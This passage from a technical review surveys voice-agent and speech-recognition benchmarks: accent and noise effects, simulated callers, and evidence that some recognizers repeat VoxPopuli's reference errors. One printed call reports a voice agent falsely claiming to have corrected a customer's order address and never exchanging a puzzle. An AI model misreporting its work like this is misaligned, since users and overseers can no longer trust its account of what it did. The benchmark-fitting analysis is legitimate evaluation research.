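|---|---|---|---|---|---|
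| Retail | 81 | 76 | 45 → 30 | 71 → 45 | 48 → 39 |
| Airline | 83 | 53 | 28 → 30 | 48 → 40 | 46 → 36 |
| Telecom | 90 | 34 | 20 → 18 | 28 → 21 | 58 → 40 |
| Average | 85 | 54 | 31 → 26 | 49 → 35 | 51 → 38 |

The agents scored 5 to 14 points lower on average with realistic audio than with clean audio. Their scores with clean audio were 34 to 54 points below GPT-5's, a much larger gap. But GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, also scored 31 points below GPT-5 without any audio.

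The domains differ a lot. In telecom, GPT-4.1 scored only 34 percent in text and xAI's voice agent beat it, so weak reasoning is probably the main obstacle. In retail, GPT-4.1 did nearly as well as GPT-5, while the Google and xAI voice agents scored about 30 points lower than GPT-4.1. Retail calls involve many names, email addresses and order numbers, which are harder to get right over the phone than in text. This division between reasoning and hearing problems is rough, since none of the voice agents is a spoken version of GPT-4.1. Giving the voice models the caller's words as text would be a cleaner test.

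### Noise, accents and interruptions

Ray and colleagues added the parts of the realistic condition to the clean retail calls one group at a time to separate their effects. The "noise" group includes muffling and packet loss, and the "turn-taking" group includes interruptions, "mm-hmm"s, coughs and asides.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
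| Noise added | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| Accents added | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Turn-taking added | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| Everything (realistic) | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

These scores vary by chance, because the language models on both ends of the call can respond differently each time. τ-Voice reports pooled scores from two runs of the clean and realistic retail tests, from which the second run's scores can be calculated. Between the first and second runs with clean audio, OpenAI's agent dropped from 71 to about 64 percent, Google's dropped from 45 to 39, and xAI's rose from 48 to 52. Noise lowered scores by two to four points, which is no more than these differences between runs. The noise results are also weak evidence about performance in loud places, because speech at 15 dB is easy to follow except during occasional bursts of noise.

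xAI's loss from accents is a different matter. Its agent completed 55 of the 114 tasks with the American voices and 34 with the others, a relative loss of 38 percent that is unlikely to be chance. Google's agent lost a single task. Oddly, xAI's agent did better with everything added than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues say that noise and turn-taking "partially" compensate, but chance is a simpler explanation for at least some of it, as the agent's realistic score was only about 35 percent in the second run.

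The turn-taking condition lowered the scores of Google's and OpenAI's agents about as much as accents lowered OpenAI's. Across all the realistic calls, Google's agent left 19 percent of the caller's turns unanswered, up from 4 percent with clean audio. OpenAI's agent wrongly stopped talking at 98 percent of the caller's "mm-hmm"s. xAI's agent interrupted the caller 84 times per 100 turns, but it already did so 44 times with clean audio, and the turn-taking condition did not lower its score.

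### What the accent result measures

The voices differ in more than accent. The Bengali caller's description specifies slow, distracted speech that sounds "like it is coming from far away", while the Senegalese caller is hurried and annoyed. Another of the five is a white woman in her eighties with no specified accent, who may sound American rather than foreign. Any of these differences could have caused xAI's agent to fail some tasks.

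In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) criticize τ-Voice for this and vary accent separately from personality. Their benchmark, built at the software company ServiceNow, also uses simulated callers, in 213 scenarios about flights, healthcare staffing and IT support. For the accent and noise tests, they ran 12 systems on 90 of these scenarios, three times each, with a French accent, coffee-shop noise or both.

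| Average change in tasks completed, in points | Seven cascades | Three end-to-end models |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 | no significant loss |
| Coffee-shop noise | −10 | −4 |
| Both | −19 | within 5 |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 11 points lower with the accented voices in τ-Voice, but the French accent in EVA-Bench did not significantly reduce its accuracy. The difference could be due to the other accents, to the moods and the distant-sounding voice, or to the tasks. EVA-Bench did not include an xAI model, so it can't confirm or refute the most striking result in τ-Voice.

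The cascades' losses are easier to explain. Across the seven cascades, the share of names, codes and dates that the recognizer got right correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. Seven is a small sample, but a causal link is plausible because a cascade's language model cannot recover a code that the recognizer got wrong.

Both benchmarks use synthetic accents, and Ray and colleagues describe their accent results as "indicative rather than definitive." A synthesizer can get the vowels of an accent right but miss its rhythm, or it can exaggerate the accent. GPT-4.1 also writes the same kind of English for every caller, whereas people speaking a second language often choose different words. Real accents may be harder for agents than these synthetic ones, since WildASR's synthetic children's speech was far easier to recognize than real children's speech. But they may also be easier,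 because an artifact in one designed voice could cause errors in an agent that handles real Bengali speakers well.

Loudness is another possible cause. Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEXWORLD*, found that some of their synthetic voices were too quiet for the detector an agent uses to determine when someone is speaking. At the detector's default setting, one voice failed to trigger the agent in all 27 sessions. The problem largely disappeared when they made the detector more sensitive. In test results, an agent that doesn't detect the caller can look the same as one that can't understand the accent. Bhosale and colleagues warn that gaps between their personas are evidence only about the personas, not the people they resemble.

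### How a call fails

In the retail tasks, the agent has to find the customer's account by email address, or by name and zip code, before it can do anything else. If it mishears "Patel" as "Battle", the lookup finds no account, and the agent should ask for the spelling, catch every letter and try again with the corrected name and the zip code from earlier in the call. If it makes a mistake at any step, it cannot open the order, so the database stays unchanged and the call fails, even if the agent would have handled the rest perfectly. Ray and colleagues found that authentication was the main bottleneck and that agents often got names and emails wrong even when the caller spelled them out.

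The one call that τ-Voice prints in full went wrong differently. The caller, Mei Patel, spoke with a Sichuan accent on a busy street and wanted to swap a jigsaw puzzle for an easier one and correct her address. Google's agent first tried and failed to look up an email address she had never given. She then began spelling her name, the agent interrupted halfway through, and she finished on her next turn. The agent found her account a minute into the call. It made one of the four required changes, correcting the address in her profile. It claimed to have corrected the address on her order but hadn't, and it never exchanged the puzzle.

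Poor audio may have contributed. The agent twice failed to answer the caller, once after packet loss damaged the words "Jigsaw first" and once after the simulator muffled the "Yes, please" that approved the exchange. But it answered other damaged turns, and poor audio does not explain the false claim about the order. The caller also contributed by not following up. After five seconds of silence she moved on to her address, and she ended the call without mentioning the puzzle again, though a parent who wanted the easier puzzle would probably have asked about it.

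Two raters looked for the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls. The 43 calls with clean audio involved tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had both solved in writing. The other 48, with realistic audio, involved tasks that most of the voice agents had completed with clean audio.

| First critical error | Most agents failed with clean audio | Most agents failed only with realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
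| Agent's reasoning or actions | 13 | 16 |
| Agent's transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent unresponsive or out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller | 9 | 5 |

Transcription errors were more common with realistic audio, but reasoning errors were just as common. Some of these tasks may be in the last column by chance, because scores vary considerably between identical runs. The clean-audio calls also leave out tasks that were too hard for GPT-4.1 in writing, so reasoning errors probably make up a larger share of all clean-audio failures than of those counted here.

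### Newer models and reasoning in real time

A text agent can think for a minute before answering, but a caller will not wait that long. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to start speaking at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at a high setting. The extra time raised its score on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning problems, from 71.8 to 96.6 percent.

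Later results suggest that reasoning can matter more than audio on τ-Voice too. Sierra's later post *τ-voice* reports that xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 reached 67 percent in April 2026, 29 points above the best score with realistic audio in the original paper. Sierra credits the model's explicit reasoning. The gain is more than twice the drop that xAI's earlier agent showed from clean to realistic audio.

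Other results make this less clear-cut. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that the same Grok model got only 52.1 percent in a separate run of τ-Voice by Artificial Analysis. In that run, GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI describes as its first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning", got 39.8 percent at its high setting, one point more than the older GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 38.8 percent, so reasoning evidently doesn't help every model with these calls.

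The 15-point difference for Grok is also a reason to be careful when comparing scores from different testers. Artificial Analysis used the same caller model and synthesizer as Sierra, but generated its own voices from adapted descriptions. It has since begun running version 2.0, which has a newer caller model, only two voices and 150 tasks, and it says the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

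DuplexWorld, from the data company Centific and the University of Maryland, tested five newer agents in the summer of 2026. Its simulated callers need help with banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, deliveries or finding their way on foot. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 completed the most tasks, 49.0 percent, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 with 43.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with 39.8 percent.

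All of the agents still misheard callers. Their word error rate on spoken credentials, such as account numbers, averaged 17.1 percent, and the best agent, GPT-Realtime-2.1, had a rate of 10.4 percent. Bhosale and colleagues interpret the average as about one misheard credential in six. The true share is probably higher, because one wrong digit makes a whole account number wrong but counts as only one word error.

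### Whether simulated callers can stand in for people

The agent's score depends on the caller's language model as well as the caller's voice. Bhosale and colleagues tested GPT-Realtime-2.1 as the agent with three models as the caller, and it completed 27, 38 and 58 percent of tasks. These figures are imprecise because each is based on 45 calls, but the difference between the highest and lowest is larger than the effect of any audio condition in τ-Voice.

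Simulated callers also make mistakes. EVA-Bench checks each call automatically and repeats it if the caller strayed from its instructions or the synthesizer garbled the words, which happened in 12 percent of trials. Ray and colleagues had no such check, and their raters blamed the caller for 14 of the 91 failures.

Seven reviewers listened to 50 EVA-Bench calls to judge whether the simulated callers seemed realistic, and approved all 50 for plausible wording, a human-sounding voice and sticking to the goal. Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic way to judge realism, which includes having people compare test calls in pairs. But a convincing simulated caller can still be easier or harder for an agent to handle than a real one, and finding out which requires calls from real people.

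No one appears to have published such a test with τ-Voice's tasks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced the closest alternative, a separate benchmark with human callers, in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026). Paid participants hold live conversations with voice agents, and 15 of the scenarios require the agent to do something, such as book a dental check-up or order pizza. The next table compares the percentage of tasks completed on τ-Voice, as reported by BestHub, with the percentage on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*.

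| Agent | τ-Voice, simulated callers | Arena, human callers | Arena, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 52.1 | 80.7 | 75.8–84.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (high) | 39.8 | 89.8 | 85.7–92.9 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8 | 85.1 | 80.8–88.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 37.7 | 71.8 | 66.4–76.7 |

Agents did far better with people than with simulated callers, but mainly because the tasks were easier. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic completed 57 percent of the Arena tasks and about 1 percent of those in DuplexWorld. Artificial Analysis also excludes conversations in which the participant strayed from the assignment.

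Grok was well ahead with simulated callers but behind GPT-Realtime-2 with human ones, by more than the margins of error. The simulated callers may suit Grok unusually well, or its reasoning may matter less for ordering a pizza than for sorting out a phone plan. Finding out which would require having people call the same agents with τ-Voice's own tasks.

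## Recognizers that respond to a benchmark's own voices

The comparisons so far have judged synthetic speech against recorded speech, which only works if a model's score on recordings reflects how well it transcribes. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) at the voice AI company Hume AI found that the score doesn't always reflect this. They tested 11 open recognizers on public test recordings. Several of the best-scoring ones output the benchmark's reference text even where the speaker said something else, apparently because something in the sound identifies the benchmark. Much of the evidence for this comes from synthetic voices.

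Most of the tests used the English part of VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament. It is one of the test sets for the Open ASR Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of recognizers. Anyone can download the recordings and the reference transcripts (the texts that count as correct), so a developer can fit a model to them, deliberately or not. Lebryk and colleagues define benchmark optimization as a gain in score that comes from peculiarities of the benchmark instead of better transcription.

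### Repeating errors in the reference

Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird describe three tests, or probes, in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a joint post by Hume and Hugging Face. The first uses mistakes in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. In one clip, a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President, I have another complaint about this procedure," but the reference starts at "Mr President", so a recognizer that transcribes the whole sentence gets two word errors. Six of the 11 models left out the "Thank you". In another clip, the speaker mentions "more than one thousand six hundred amendments", which the reference gives as "more than 1 amendments". Four models wrote "1" or "one". "More than 1 amendments" is ungrammatical, so a general knowledge of English is unlikely to have produced it.

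The team measured how often each model does this:

acceptance rate = places where the model outputs the reference version / all places tested

To find reference errors without listening to every clip, they ran four recognizers and flagged the words where all four agreed with each other but not with the reference. When one of the four was being tested, they used only the other three. The method found 1,113 errors, in about 40 percent of the clips and 3 percent of the words. Of these errors, 93 percent also appear in a set of human corrections from Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026).

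The six models in the upper part of the table had a WER of 5.4 to 5.8 percent on VoxPopuli, and the other five had 6.5 percent or more. The last column covers recordings of the European Parliament from June 2026, which the team collected in the same way as VoxPopuli. None of the models can have trained on these recordings.

| Model | Acceptance rate, errors found by recognizers, % | Errors found by people, % | 2026 recordings, % |
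|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 52 | 12 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 41 | 15 |
| Granite Speech | 21 | 42 | 12 |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21 | 39 | 17 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 38 | 19 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 38 | 12 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Moonshine | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Voxtral Mini | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The models with the best scores repeated the most errors from the reference transcripts. This is partly an effect of the scoring, which counts a repeated error as correct. With errors in 3 percent of the reference words, a model that repeats 30 percent of them lowers its WER by almost a point. The six leading models repeated 22 percent on average and the others 5 percent, which makes a difference of about half a point. The two groups' WERs differ by at least 0.7 points, so repeated errors could explain much of the leaders' advantage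 but probably not all of it.

Four of the lower five models supplied the votes that selected the errors, which could have made those four look better. The models rank in almost the same order on the human corrections, which removes that worry. The rates are higher on the human corrections, probably because people also corrected small differences, such as "it is" for "it's", that a recognizer can easily get wrong by accident.

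On the 2026 recordings, five of the six leaders repeated fewer errors, while Phi-4's rate stayed the same. Four of the other five models repeated more, which familiarity with the benchmark can't explain. The errors in the new references may be easier to make, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the individual rates. That gap shrank from 17 points to 4, so most of the leaders' extra errors seem to depend on the VoxPopuli recordings.

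### Filling in a silenced number

For the second probe, Lebryk and colleagues silenced every mention of a particular number in a clip, plus 120 milliseconds on each side to remove any trace of it. A recognizer should skip the silenced number. In one clip about "the 2011 draft budget", one of the 11 models still wrote "2011" with the year silenced.

That could be a sensible guess from the surrounding words. To allow for guessing, the team calculated what they call the audio lift:

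λ(r) = [log p(r | x) − log p(r | x₀)] / |r|

Here r is the number as it appears in the reference, |r| is its length in characters, x is the recording with the number silenced, and x₀ is the same clip with all sound removed. Each p is the probability the model assigns to the number given the preceding text. Suppose a model gives "2011" a probability of 1 in 1,000 with no sound and 1 in 10 with the recording. The recording makes the right answer 100 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, which divided by four characters gives a lift of 1.15.

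The team calculated the lift for 115 sentences, first in the original recordings and then in three kinds of synthetic voice, always with the number silenced.

| Model | Original recordings | Clones of VoxPopuli speakers | Clones of 2026 speakers | Stock voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 1.52 | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Canary-Qwen | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
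| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Granite Speech | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

A positive lift proves little by itself, because the recording still contains the words after the gap, which help a model guess, while the fully silent clip does not. Whisper has a higher lift than Higgs or Phi-4, even though it hardly ever repeated a wrong reference.

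The comparison between voices is more informative because the words and the missing number stay the same. For a four-character number, Cohere's lift means that the original recording made the right answer about 440 times as likely, while the stock voice made it only about 9 times as likely. Lift also fell for Canary, Higgs and Phi-4 by more than chance would explain. Whisper's lift rose, so synthetic speech doesn't make the numbers harder to guess in general.

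In the actual transcripts, the effect was less widespread. Cohere filled in 18.5 percent of the silenced numbers on a set of VoxPopuli clips and 7.4 percent on the 2026 recordings. For the other five leading models, the two rates differed by about three percentage points or less. Rates were higher on the LibriSpeech audiobook collection, at up to 40 percent for the top models. But LibriSpeech consists of readings from published books, so a model might have learned some of the sentences as text. Several models had lower rates on 2026 readings by newly active audiobook volunteers.

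### Switching spelling to suit the dataset

The third probe uses words with two spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli always has "Mr", while LibriSpeech has "Mister". LibriSpeech also has "any one" in some transcripts and "anyone" in others, depending on the book. Because "any one" is two words and "anyone" is one, choosing the wrong form counts as two word errors.

A model that always writes "Mister" would get that spelling right throughout LibriSpeech without having learned anything about the benchmark. Lebryk and colleagues therefore calculated how often a model matches the reference for each of the two spellings and took the lower figure, which they called the switch rate. A model that always uses one spelling has a switch rate of 0, and one that picks at random has an expected rate of at most 50 percent. Six of the 11 models were significantly above 50 percent for "Mr" and "Mister",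 and some reached about 90 percent. Eight exceeded 50 percent for "any one" and "anyone".

This is weaker evidence of a response to sound, because the wording also gives clues. Six models wrote "any one" in "whatever happened we should not shoot any one", but only two wrote it in a sentence about camouflage, which reads like something from a more modern book. A good editor might make the same choices from the text alone. The probe also misses some models. Phi-4 never writes "Mister", so its switch rate on that pair is zero even though it repeats many wrong references.

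### Synthetic voices as an instrument

Most studies in the earlier sections used synthetic speech as a substitute for recordings, but Lebryk and colleagues used it to change the voice while keeping the words. They used the TTS system Qwen3-TTS to synthesize what the VoxPopuli speakers had actually said, including the words missing from the references. They cloned the voices of speakers from the VoxPopuli test set and from the 2026 recordings, and also used a stock voice. They kept a clip only if at least one of the 11 recognizers transcribed it perfectly, which guards against the mispronunciations that caused false alarms in the study by Lau and colleagues.

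Six models left out "Thank you, Mr President" when transcribing the original recording. Five left it out when a clone of the same speaker said the sentence, one when a clone of a 2026 speaker said it, and none when the stock voice did. In general, the models kept much of this behavior with clones of VoxPopuli speakers, while the stock voice weakened it for many of them. On 707 passages with wrong references, read in the stock voice, Cohere, Canary, Granite and Parakeet repeated the reference only 1 to 2 percent of the time.

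Clear pronunciation can't explain the difference between the stock voice and the clones. A parliamentarian may mumble a routine "thank you" that a synthesizer pronounces clearly, but the stock voice and the clones come from the same synthesizer, and both pronounce it. The cue may be the speaker's identity, but it could also be the sound of the room and microphone, some of which a clone can pick up from a parliamentary recording.

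Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) had published an early version of this synthetic-voice test and the three probes a month earlier in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*. In that version too, most of the benchmark-specific behavior disappeared when the voice was generic.

### Turning the behavior on and off

Lebryk and colleagues also changed the sound around the misquoted words but kept the original voice. In one version, they cut clips down to those words plus one word on either side. In another, they kept the full clip and added eight seconds of ordinary conversation at the end. Later sound can affect how earlier words are transcribed because many recognizers encode the whole clip before producing text.

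The next table gives the percentage of wrong references that the six leaders repeated. The last column comes from a change inside the model, explained below.

| Model | Full clip | Cut to a few words | Conversation added | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Granite Speech | 21 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21 | 12 | 3 | – |
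| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

Adding conversation made five of the six models far more faithful to the recording. Adding another VoxPopuli clip left those models' rates unchanged, so the extra audio itself wasn't the reason. Adding VoxPopuli audio to sentences in the cloned voices of 2026 speakers had the opposite effect, though a weaker one. Five models repeated wrong references 4 to 10 percentage points more often than they did with other speech added, while Granite's rate again hardly changed. Adding VoxPopuli audio to sentences in the stock voice had only a tiny effect, and only on Phi-4 and Cohere.

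The models can evidently transcribe the words they leave out. In a set of speeches that open with "thank you", Cohere never transcribed the phrase when given the full clip, but it did for 94 percent of the openings when given only the opening. Phi-4 also left the phrase out of every full transcript, but included it 61 percent of the time when asked to translate the speech into Spanish.

For the last column, the team examined the numbers that a recognizer's encoder produces from sound. They made two versions of each of 22 recordings from 2026, one with added VoxPopuli audio and one with added audiobook speech. They then averaged the difference between the encoder's outputs for the two versions, using only the original part of each clip. The result is a direction in the encoder's internal space that roughly represents "this sounds like VoxPopuli". Removing that direction at one layer nearly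 eliminated the repeated errors in Cohere, Canary and Parakeet and reduced them in Granite. Measured against corrected transcripts, the WER of these models fell by 25 to 40 percent. Adding the direction to speech in the stock voice raised the acceptance rate from 1 to 11 percent in Canary and by smaller amounts in the other three, while adding a random direction had no effect.

This is good evidence that how the audio sounds overall causes the errors in those models, because the direction came from different recordings and still worked on VoxPopuli. The direction had no effect in Phi-4, and in Higgs any change strong enough to have an effect garbled the transcripts. Both models responded to added conversation, so the cue affects them too, but a single adjustment to the encoder does not capture how.

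### What changes when someone re-voices a known benchmark

A score on a re-voiced benchmark can therefore change because the new speech is easier or harder to transcribe, or because it lacks the cue that led the model to the expected text.

The result also depends on which text the tester synthesizes. If a synthesizer reads VoxPopuli's reference transcripts, the new audio matches the references, including their mistakes, so every model's WER should fall. Whisper repeated 2 percent of the reference errors in the original test, so its WER would fall by about 2.9 points. Cohere repeated 30 percent of them, so its WER would fall by only about 2.1 points. Cohere's lead over Whisper would shrink by 0.8 points even if the synthetic voice were as easy to transcribe as the original speakers.

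If the tester synthesizes what the speakers really said but keeps the faulty references, the models that used to repeat the errors score worse instead. For Cohere with the stock voice, this would raise WER by almost a point. These are rough estimates, but the top six models are within 0.4 points of each other, so such effects could easily change their order. The effects are far too small to explain the 18-point gap that Lau and colleagues found between recorded and synthetic LibriSpeech.

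Correcting the reference transcripts has a similar effect without any synthesis. When Artificial Analysis corrected the VoxPopuli transcripts by hand, the average WER fell by 3.5 points and Whisper Large V3's fell by 5.1. Only Google's Chirp 2 scored worse, by 1.4 points.

Noise can also remove the cue. White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB reduced the acceptance rate from 22 to 3 percent for Canary, from 17 to 4 for Parakeet and from 20 to 7 for Higgs, but had little effect on overall WER. Cohere, Granite and Phi-4 kept repeating the errors despite the noise. If a tester adds noise to a well-known test set, part of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from the missing cue, and that part will differ between models.

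To separate the causes, a tester can use one synthesizer to produce the same sentences in clones of the benchmark's speakers and in clones of comparable speakers from elsewhere. If a model does better only with the benchmark's speakers, a likely reason is that it uses their voices as a cue. Using clones to bring a synthetic test closer to its recordings, as Tuncer and colleagues do with Turkish speech, also calls for some caution. When the recordings come from a well-known benchmark, the clones may preserve this cue, and results on the two versions will then agree partly because both contain it.

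### How recognizers do on private recordings

A model can repeat a benchmark's errors and still be good at transcription. RW-Voice-EQ Bench, which Hume published in July 2026, includes a test of 40 recognizers on about 17 hours of private English recordings, with reference transcripts that at least three people checked. Cohere's model repeated more wrong references than any other in the probes, but it was among the ten best recognizers on these recordings. Canary-Qwen did comparatively well on conversation. Both are good recognizers, although their VoxPopuli scores exaggerate their lead.

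ElevenLabs' Scribe had the lowest average WER, at 6.7 percent, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest among open models, at 7.4 percent. The table shows the range of error rates among the ten best systems.

| Speech | WER, ten best systems, % |
|---|---|
| Native English accents | 4.4–7.0 |
| Second-language varieties, such as Indian and Nigerian English | 6.6–13.0 |
| Background music | 2.6–4.0 |
| Background noise, such as crowds and traffic | 12.5–19.5 |
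| Conversation between two people | 6.5–8.8 |

All ten systems also made more errors on excited or amused speech than on angry or fearful speech, by 3.3 to 5.1 points. Ayllon and colleagues suggest that training data contains too little joyful speech. The clips came from online videos, and the speakers and words differed between emotions, so the emotion in the voice may not be the only cause. Laughter could also make many words harder to recognize.

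The benchmark also covers TTS systems, voice agents and models that judge audio. When choosing which of 48 emotions a clip expressed, the best judge was right 22.7 percent of the time. The best judge did better at deciding which of two clips expressed a given emotion more strongly, with 88.5 percent correct against 50 percent for guessing. Such models may therefore be more useful for comparing clips than for labeling them.

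The other result comes from 15 voice agents that received the same scenes either as audio or as a transcript. On nine natural scenes, four agents responded better to the audio than to the transcript and ten responded worse. On ten scripted scenes, ten responded better and five worse. With so few scenes, the main lesson is that a test of whether agents use tone of voice can give opposite results depending on the material.

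### Limits and responses

The three probes tested only open models, so it is unknown how commercial recognizers would do. The probes used two English collections, but the probe based on wrong references, which gave the clearest results, used only VoxPopuli.

Lebryk and colleagues do not know how the behavior arises in training. Test recordings may have leaked into the training data. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, 40 percent of the test speakers also appear in the training set, but that overlap doesn't seem to matter, since the six leaders repeated 22 percent of the errors for those speakers and 26 percent for the others. Developers may also have selected the versions of their models that scored best on the benchmark.

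It is also possible that nobody set out to game the test. VoxPopuli has an official training set, and if its transcripts leave out the same courtesies, a model trained on it will learn to leave them out of similar-sounding speech. This would fit the team's observation that most of the high-acceptance models had trained on less than a million hours of speech, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR, because each dataset has more influence in a smaller collection. The score would still overstate how well the model transcribes other speech.

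None of the companies behind the six leading models, which include NVIDIA, IBM and Microsoft, appears to have replied publicly. Hugging Face responded to the findings in August by adding a "Benchmark fitting" tab that shows how often each listed model repeats VoxPopuli's errors and switches its spelling. It had already added private test sets in May, as Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains.

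## Synthetic copies of Turkish recordings: what makes a synthetic test informative

Tuncer and colleagues used voice clones to make a synthetic test behave more like a recorded one, whereas Lebryk and colleagues used them to find out what recognizers respond to. Tuncer's group had earlier tried nine TTS engines for Turkish and found that none produced a test set more informative about a recognizer's error rate than 31 real recordings. For *Synthetic Twins*, they made several synthetic copies of each of 507 recordings, changing the voice, the channel and the speaking rate in turn. The best set of copies was as informative as 70 to 122 recordings because its overall error rate was close to that of the real recordings, although the recognizers still often failed on different sentences in the two sets.

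### From a stock voice to a close copy

The recordings come from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud on their own devices. The part the team used doesn't identify speakers, so for each recording they used a speaker-recognition program to search 9,650 others for the most similar voice reading a different sentence. They kept 507 of the original 743 recordings, those with a good match and a usable pitch estimate. In 265 pairs, both recordings had a gender label, and the labels always agreed.

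They then had the open-source synthesizer XTTS read the same sentences in five ways:

- **Stock voice:** one of four voices built into XTTS.
- **Matched pitch:** the built-in voice with the typical pitch closest to the volunteer's.
- **Clone:** an imitation of the volunteer, made from the matching recording of a different sentence.
- **Clone with channel:** the clone, processed to sound as if it came from the volunteer's device. The team adjusted its balance of frequencies, added noise from the quietest parts of the recording, matched the loudness and compressed the result to MP3, the format of Common Voice.
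- **Clone with channel and speaking rate:** the same, with the clone speaking at the volunteer's pace.

Two more copies fall outside this sequence. One is the stock voice with the volunteer's channel, which separates the effect of the channel from that of the speaker. The other is a clone made from the target recording. A tester with no recording of the sentence couldn't make this clone, so it serves as an upper limit on what cloning can do.

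Six recognizers transcribed everything: three sizes of Whisper, Meta's MMS, Qwen3-ASR, and a version of Meta's XLS-R trained on Common Voice. The team later repeated the main comparisons with 19 recognizers.

### Four kinds of agreement

Before computing any results, Tuncer and colleagues set pass marks for four kinds of agreement between synthetic and recorded speech.

| Level | What it compares | Pass mark |
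|---|---|---|
| Ranking | order of the recognizers by WER | Kendall's τ of at least 0.80, with at least 90% of clearly different pairs in the right order |
| Absolute error | each recognizer's WER on the two versions | a gap of at most 2 points for at least 80% of recognizers |
| Sentence difficulty | WER of each sentence, averaged over recognizers | Spearman's ρ of at least 0.60, with at most 20% false alarms |
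| Calibration | real WER and a prediction of it from synthetic WER, using a formula fitted to the other recognizers | an average error of at most 3 points |

To pass, a set also had to meet the threshold reliably when the team resampled the sentences. The team reports results for its copies on the first three levels but not on calibration.

### How many recordings a synthetic set is worth

A pass mark doesn't tell a tester how much recording work a synthetic set could replace. Tuncer and colleagues therefore also calculate what they call its worth. Someone who estimates a recognizer's WER from a few random recordings will miss the true value by some amount, and the expected miss shrinks as the sample grows. The worth of a synthetic set S is the number of recordings, n, at which the expected miss equals the error of the synthetic set:

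E|Ŵ(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|

Here W is the recognizer's WER on all the real recordings, Ŵ(n) is its WER on n of them drawn at random, and W(S) is its WER on the synthetic set. E is the average over many random draws. The team averages over recognizers to get one number.

A random sample of n recordings misses the true error rate by about 0.8σ/√n on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the error rate across sentences. If σ were 20 points, for example, 16 recordings would miss by 4 points on average (0.8 × 20 / 4) and 64 recordings would miss by 2. A synthetic set that is off by 4 points would then be as informative as 16 recordings, and one that is off by 2 points would be as informative as 64, so halving the gap quadruples the number of recordings that the synthetic set matches.

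Generating more sentences doesn't help once the set is reasonably large, because the gap between synthetic and recorded speech stays the same. Large surveys can have the same problem. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, studied a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week. It overestimated vaccination so much that in April 2021 a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been as accurate. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, apply a similar idea to language models that simulate survey answers. They warn that too many simulated answers give an estimate that looks precise but is still biased.

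### What each step changed

The table gives the results for XTTS with six recognizers. The gap is the synthetic WER minus the real WER, so a negative gap means the copies were too easy. The size of the gap is the average of its absolute values over the recognizers.

| Copies | Sentence agreement (ρ) | False alarms, % | Gap, points | Size of gap, points | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | 0.38 | 24 | −5.7 | 5.8 | 9 |
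| Matched pitch | 0.38 | 23 | −7.9 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Stock voice with channel | 0.35 | 24 | −1.8 | 1.9 | 45 |
| Clone | 0.44 | 25 | +0.5 | 3.6 | 32 |
| Clone with channel | 0.44 | 26 | +5.2 | 5.2 | 19 |
| Clone with channel and rate | 0.41 | 29 | +13.5 | 13.5 | 3 |
| Clone of the target recording | 0.51 | 24 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 32 |
| The real recordings | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 251 |

The 507 real recordings are worth only 251 because the team selected them for a good voice match rather than at random, and their WER differs slightly from that of the full set. Judging by the figures, they seem slightly easier than the rest, which would lower the worth of copies that are too easy. This may be why worth doesn't always follow the size of the gap exactly.

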